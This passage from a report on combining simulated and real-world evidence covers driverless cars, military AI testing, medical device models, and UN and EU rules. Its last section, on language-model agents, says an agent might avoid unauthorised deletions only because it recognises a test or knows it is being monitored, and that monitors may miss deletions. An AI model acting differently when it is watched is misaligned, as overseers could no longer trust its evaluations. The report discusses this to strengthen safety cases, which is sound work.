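This prior gives 82.7% confidence without the winter evidence and 84.7% with it. The worst-case confidence can't be higher than these figures unless the paper's calculation used a condition it doesn't state. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence falls to about 76%. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the car never fails in winter, and in this prior a car that never fails in winter is unsafe in summer. To get much benefit from the winter record, the assessor therefore needs a reason to rule out such a car, for example evidence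 that the car being assessed can cope with summer crowds and cyclists.

For a software update, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs. The result of a case can change only if the versions behave differently in it, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases in which the versions behave differently

Log replay works well for measuring this share, because a recording stays valid for as long as the new software gives the same commands as the old. If the versions differ on one trip in 1,000, the old record can't support a claim that the failure rate is much below one in 1,000 trips, but the developers know which trips to focus their new tests on. The approach works best for a small fix. Retraining a neural network may change its output slightly on every trip, which would make the formula of little use.

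The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) suggests full operational testing after substantial changes and limited integration testing after small or moderate ones, provided that the effects of new subsystems simply add to those of the old ones. A retrained network can violate that condition even when engineers have changed very little code.

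Developers can also limit the consequences of being wrong by releasing cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method from Bishop and colleagues that bases the size of each stage on a conservative prediction of how long the cars will drive without failing. Developers start with a few cars and use their driving record to justify adding more.

### Joining military test phases

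Contractor, developmental and operational tests of a military system rarely come in pairs. In an older report, *Linking Information Across the Acquisition Process*, the National Academies say that Bayesian methods could in principle combine every source of information about a weapon, but that some cases would need difficult modelling and new methods.

Seif and colleagues propose five practical steps for systems with AI:

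1. Share summaries of the test data.
2. Record the fidelity of each model and the test conditions.
3. Work out how the models and their results relate to each other.
4. Combine tests that look inside the software with tests that only observe its output.
5. Develop methods to calculate a joint result.

The first step makes sense because contractors are reluctant to share their data. In the drone example, a map of the objects the detector missed shows that most were near the edges of the picture. Military testers could use that map to plan their own flights without seeing the contractor's training data.

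The third and fifth steps are much harder. A detector's score on blurred video doesn't determine its score in fog, and the framework has no formula to convert one into the other. Seif and colleagues point to materials science, where researchers combine models at scales from atoms to whole components, but say these methods still need to be adapted to AI. Materials scientists can use known physics to connect the scales, but testers have no equivalent theory for how a neural network's errors change between a video game and a battlefield.

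### Using cheap tests to choose expensive ones

Multi-fidelity testing can avoid having to weight one kind of result against another if it uses the low-fidelity results, which take fewer resources to produce, only to choose which high-fidelity tests to run. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) does this with two driving simulators. The low-fidelity simulator gives the software the true positions of objects and uses simplified physics. The high-fidelity simulator models vehicle physics in detail and, for one of the two driving systems tested, also simulates the sensors.

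The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a program to predict when the two would agree on a pass or failure. A search algorithm then generated increasingly dangerous scenarios. Each scenario ran in the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement was above 80%, and in the slower one otherwise. The researchers rechecked the reported failures in the slower simulator. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search, with the same time limit for each method. The "learned substitute" is a model that predicts test results without running a simulator.

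| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Learned substitute | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the learned substitute. It also used 31% fewer compute-intensive runs than testing with that simulator alone.

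Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to predicting when the simulators will agree, but another of their results suggests that this explains only part of them. SimFusion's advantage over choosing between the simulators at random was only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. Random choice must therefore have found far more failures than the slow simulator did alone, so much of the benefit seems to come from mixing fast and slow runs.

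The simulator that needs less computation also missed many failures. The researchers reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed there in the more computationally demanding simulator, and 20% of the sample failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane change. Missing that many failures is acceptable in a search for bugs, since the alternative is to find fewer of them, but it would be unacceptable to treat the passes as evidence that the remaining scenarios are safe.

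The slower test in this study was still a simulation. Replacing it with tests of a real car would require several hundred real runs just to train the program that predicts agreement, and the fast simulator would have to run the same cases.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

A cruder method is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With 20 failures in 10,000 runs and a factor of five, a developer would assume a real failure rate of 1%. The method is easy to explain, and it is cautious if the factor is large enough.

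The 200 real runs can't establish the right safety factor. Their failure rate is five times the simulated one, but the 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.6 to 18, even if the simulated rate is exact. Earlier systems provide a better basis. If a new system is of the same kind as n earlier ones, the chance that its ratio of real to simulated failure rates exceeds all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). So the largest ratio among 19 earlier systems would be a safety factor with 95% confidence. But few developers have tested 19 comparable systems in the same simulator, with enough real failures to measure each ratio well.

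The same factor may also not suit different systems. In the SimFusion experiments, the two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, although each system had its own pair of simulators. In the model-car study, full simulation produced failures that didn't occur in reality for one system and missed real failures for the other.

A safety factor fails completely when the simulator leaves out the cause of a failure, because multiplying a simulated rate of zero by five still gives zero. Applying the factor to the upper limit of the simulated rate avoids a literal zero, but enough simulated runs can make that limit as small as the developer likes. Adding a fixed margin instead of multiplying solves this problem, though a developer who adds one percentage point can never support a claim of less than 1%. Safety factors are easiest to defend for quantities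 such as braking distance, where engineers understand the physics and can measure the variation.

### When the sources disagree

In the worked example, the failure rate was 0.2% in the simulator and 1% in the real test, a gap that could be due to chance. If the true rate were 0.2%, there would be about a 6% chance of two or more failures in 200 real runs. Developers should first check whether chance could explain the gap, then look for differences in the cases and in the definition of failure. If the real runs all took place at night, for example, the simulator's rate may be accurate for average driving.

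If the disagreement remains, the developers need to find its cause. Rerunning the two real failures in the simulator would be more informative than averaging the two rates, since the average may describe neither setting. If the simulated taxi passes both, the developers can look for what the simulator lacks, and they shouldn't use the simulator to estimate this failure rate until they find what is missing.

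Some Bayesian methods automatically give less weight to outside data that conflict with the new results, but they can respond only to conflicts that the real data reveal. Suppose a simulator estimates a failure rate of one in 100,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000. There is an 82% chance that 200 real runs will contain no failures, in which case the two sources will appear to agree. The method would then keep giving weight to a simulator that is wrong by a factor of 100.

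Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are unlikely to share the same errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend seeking such "convergent evidence" when companies use several language-model agents together. They suggest combining simulations, data from real operation, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to cause failures, while gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do. This doesn't produce a single failure rate, but it may be the more honest approach when nobody can justify how much weight to give each source. The methods still need to differ enough that they don't share errors. For example, a language model that both plays the users in the simulation and grades the records from real operation may overlook the same problem in both.

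## How regulators and safety cases use simulated evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Developers can use one to argue that different kinds of evidence are good enough as a whole, even when nobody can justify a formula for combining them. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and new UN rules extend them to automated driving.

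### One claim and its evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the taxi is acceptably safe on this city's streets", and divides it into claims narrow enough to test. Suppose one of these is that the taxi stops in time in at least 99% of cases where a child runs into the road and hard braking could still prevent a collision. The developers have three sources of evidence for this claim.

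| Source | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40 failures in 20,000 varied runs | Simulated children may be easier to detect than real ones |
| Test track | 60 stops in 60 runs, all within 30 cm of the simulated stopping point | The track was dry and well lit, and the dummy never hesitated |
| Silent running | Brake command early enough in all 100 real cases | The human driver may have approached more slowly than the taxi would |

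*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), calls such doubts defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. The templates include generic defeaters that a reviewer can check against each part of an argument. The developers must then answer each one with more evidence, narrow the claim or openly accept the remaining doubt.

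In this example, the track tests resolve most of the doubt about simulated braking, at least on dry roads. They resolve little of the doubt about detection, because every test used the same dummy in good light. Silent running does address detection, but even after 100 cases with no late braking, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of late braking at about 3%.

The 99% claim therefore still depends on the simulated images, and pooling the results would have hidden this. The developers could lower the claim to about 97% or collect around 300 clean cases. If a child runs out once in 1,000 trips, collecting those cases would take about 300,000 trips of silent running.

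A company that writes a safety case wants approval, so it may not look hard for a defeater that would undermine its argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

### Where the UN rules apply

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They have similar technical content but belong to different treaties and take effect in different ways.

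Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the regulation on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. It won't bind countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is too early for this regulation.

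The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a vote by the forum establishes the regulation, but each country must then begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. Manufacturers therefore don't have a single date by which they must comply.

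American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually steps in only after a problem appears. The agency is now updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists safety cases and testing methods among the possible chapters of the updated guidance, with public comments open until 31 July 2027. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

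### What manufacturers must show about a simulator

Under the rules, manufacturers should combine simulation, track tests and road tests, together called the three pillars. The rules also require a credibility assessment, a documented check that a simulator is good enough for its stated use. The assessment covers the toolchain, meaning all the software that produces a simulated result.

In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes the draft Global Technical Regulation from the viewpoint of an engineer at a simulation company. The draft requires manufacturers to document the simulation toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes amendments proposed two weeks before the vote, including a new paragraph on documenting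 the scope and limitations of each toolchain.

Separate documentation makes sense because a company may use one simulator for braking and another for camera images. The taxi's developers might state that their braking simulator is valid on dry and wet asphalt up to 60 km/h, but not on ice. A successful simulated test on ice would then not support the safety case.

Explaining a discrepancy is useful but doesn't remove it. If the taxi stops for a dummy in simulation but hits it on the track, the developers may find that the simulated camera produces clearer images in poor light than the real one does. They still have to correct the camera model or stop using it for tests in poor light, because otherwise it will keep producing results that are too good.

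Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, also requires manufacturers to show that their tests cover the operational domain. The manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge coverage. Assessors then check whether the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests is enough to support the claims. A safety case counts as robust only if its tests provide "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the operational domain.

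Real-world testing is one of the three pillars, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it also says that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". However, a distance total alone gives little information about which conditions the car met.

Combined coverage can also be misleading. Suppose the developers test the taxi on the track only in dry daylight and in simulation only on rainy nights. Together the tests cover both conditions, but no physical test has checked the simulator's accuracy on rainy nights. Assessors need to compare the coverage figures with the conditions in which the manufacturer has validated the toolchain.

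### Confirmatory tests

Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may choose scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can lie inside the operational domain, at its edge or outside it.

A track test doesn't appear to be automatic. Under the June amendments, the detailed track procedures apply when confirmatory track testing takes place or is required. The Commission's proposal also allows virtual confirmatory tests if the toolchain is suitable for the scenario. If the authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, such a test can show whether the manufacturer reported its results correctly, but it will miss the same failures that the manufacturer's simulations missed.

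SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, suggested two clarifications in April. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one would define the purpose of confirmatory tests as checking the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, but would make an exception for road tests because nobody can repeat them exactly. The other would let assessors request evidence on situations the manufacturer had left out.

A small number of track tests can realistically check whether the manufacturer's reported results are accurate. If one in ten of those results were wrong, repeating 20 of them chosen at random would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one error. The same number of tests is almost useless for estimating how safe the taxi is, because 20 track runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

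### Numerical thresholds or judgement

The rules don't specify how closely simulated and real results must agree. London reports that the draft sets no required level of fidelity, and that quality should instead be in proportion to the risk. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of a March meeting describes the regulations as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

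An older European rule takes a similar approach to agreement between simulated and physical results. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires a physical test to check a mathematical model used for vehicle approval. Comparability "shall be proven", but the passage gives no tolerance for differences between the results. The manufacturer must report any change to the model that is likely to invalidate the earlier check, and the authority can then ask for a new check.

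The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, considers the draft's rules on simulation too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objects that the rules give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could face open-ended testing. A rule can set detailed paperwork requirements without defining what result is sufficient, so the two complaints are compatible.

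Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but its concern is enforcement. The draft requires a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and without a way to measure that, NHTSA would find it hard to prove that a manufacturer had fallen short. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is one attempt at such a measure, but the rules don't adopt any.

Mutual recognition strengthens the case for numerical criteria, because two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator. A manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient one for an approval that other countries would recognize. The regulation sets competence requirements for authorities, but when Switzerland asked about them in January, the British representative explained that they apply only to the authority granting the approval.

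The case against a single threshold is that the same error can be harmless in one test and change the result of another. Suppose a rule allowed a 5% error in braking distance, which is about 70 centimetres for a taxi braking hard from 50 km/h. The error wouldn't matter if the taxi stopped two metres short of a child, but it could if the taxi stopped half a metre short. London adds that accuracy depends on how engineers configure a simulator, which makes toolchains hard to compare. An industry group is trying to develop standard measures of simulation quality.

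It would probably be better for manufacturers to set a numerical tolerance for each claim before they compare the results. The taxi's developers could calculate how large a braking error would have to be to change the result, commit to a tolerance well below that, and let the authority judge whether it is strict enough. This would avoid an arbitrary universal number and stop manufacturers from deciding afterwards that whatever agreement they found was sufficient.

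### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers must continue to monitor their vehicles after approval. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The vehicles also need a data storage system, and the June amendments would require it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

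Carmakers dispute what should count as a reportable event. The draft defines one injury threshold by "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another threshold depends on whether a tow truck removed the vehicle, but a minor knock can disable a driverless car by damaging a sensor. The Alliance prefers the thresholds NHTSA already uses in its Standing General Order.

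Consumer Reports wants incident reports to include more information, such as the distance driven. A safety case needs that information too. For example, the claim that the taxi stops for a child in at least 99% of avoidable cases implies an average of no more than ten failures per 1,000 cases. If the fleet had 25, chance would be very unlikely to explain the excess. But incident reports would contain only the 25 failures, so the company would also have to count the times the taxi stopped in time.

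The European Commission has suggested changes in papers from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The changes would set measurable criteria for each class of event, including thresholds for the change in speed during a crash, and would require findings from vehicles in service to lead to corrective action and a review of the approval.

The Commission is also studying leading indicators, which record warning signs such as near misses. It tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle in front, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5). Most individual alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. The indicator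 is more promising for tracking whether a fleet is getting safer or more dangerous, although the pattern could differ for driverless cars.

### Draft guidance and unfinished rules

A draft guidance document explains the two regulations and gives examples of suitable evidence. It covers the credibility of simulations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduces no new obligations. The forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be about six weeks or more after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. Some governments wanted to finish sooner, but others said that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

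Assessors have earlier material to work from. The UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on the same subject for the EU's rules on automated driving.

The new regulations also need some corrections. In October, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements without provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer's safety case could therefore have to include a claim that nobody is required to check.

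Japan raised a harder problem with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Investigators can have trouble explaining or reproducing such a system's behaviour. The taxi's safety case separated detection from braking, so each source of evidence could support one part. Developers of an end-to-end system may not be able to observe detection separately, and would need more evidence about how the whole car behaves.

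### Replacing physical tests

Governments and carmakers are also discussing whether vehicle regulations in general could allow virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones. GlobalAutoRegs describes a workshop on this question. The United Kingdom and the European Commission presented a proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, presented a "multi-layer" approach.

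The participants still have to settle definitions, levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications that authorities would need. They suggested another workshop in January and a small working group to improve the British and European proposal.

Safety margins matter more when a virtual test replaces a physical one than in the rules on automated driving, which still include physical tests. Suppose a car must stop within 40 metres, and its simulator has been wrong by up to two metres in earlier comparisons. A simulated stop at 39 metres shouldn't count as a pass, but one at 36 metres reasonably could. Like safety factors, this kind of margin works for braking but would be much harder to apply to whether a neural network recognizes a child.

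### Medical devices and the US military

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more systematic way to decide how good a simulator must be. Under its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The manufacturer then assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

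Suppose a company makes a hip implant in ten sizes. It could use a simulation to find the size most likely to break and then test that size physically. The simulation would have some influence on the decision, but the physical test would catch many of its mistakes. If the company used the simulation instead of any physical test, it would need much stronger evidence that the simulation is credible. The company sets its credibility goals in advance, gathers the evidence and then assesses whether the simulation is adequate for its role.

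By the same reasoning, a simulator for the taxi can be fairly crude if it is used only to choose which cases to run on the track, but it needs close validation if it replaces track tests. The FDA's guidance sets no universal tolerance either. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would suit a simulation of braking better than one in which a language model plays a patient.

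The US Defense Department's February 2025 guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, advises military testers but does not set conditions for approval. In this respect it is closer to the UN's draft guidance than to Regulation No. 185.

The department uses a process called verification, validation and accreditation for simulators in general. Verification checks that the software correctly implements the intended model, and validation checks how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. A drone simulator accredited for planning flights would need a new accreditation before testers used it to estimate how often the drone misidentifies a vehicle. This requirement should discourage testers from relying on models built for another purpose,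 a habit Freeman found in her 2024 review.

### Language models and agents

No official rules for language models are as detailed as the UN rules on toolchains. The closest document is probably the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, its chapter on safety and security calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results should be a good guide to behaviour outside the test. It also includes commitments to monitor models after release and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set out how to validate a simulated user or software tool.

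OpenAI has gone further in one respect by adopting safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. This is the company's own policy, so it doesn't give an outside authority the power to refuse approval.

The staged reviews could work much like the stages of testing for a driverless taxi. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent deletes data without permission in fewer than one task in 10,000. Before staff use the agent, the developers could replay old tasks with simulated tools, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, and run other tasks on real but isolated computers. Staff use would then provide real-world evidence for the review before public release. By the rule of three, supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 monitored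 tasks without an unauthorized deletion. That is feasible for a company whose researchers have already replayed about 120,000 of its employees' tasks.

A reviewer could raise defeaters against this argument. The simulated tools may respond differently from real ones, the monitor may miss some deletions, and customers may give the agent tasks that OpenAI's staff never would. The developers could address all of these by adapting methods that the UN rules already use, such as a statement of the simulator's scope and in-service reports.

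Unlike a safety case for a car, one for an AI agent needs to consider evaluation awareness as a defeater. The agent may leave data alone in the replay because it recognizes a test, and it may also behave differently during staff use if it knows that someone is monitoring it. As with GPT-6 Astra, excluding the runs in which the agent mentions a test would remove only part of this doubt. A safety case that relies on replayed tasks should therefore state how much of its claim would still hold if the agent had recognized every task as a test.
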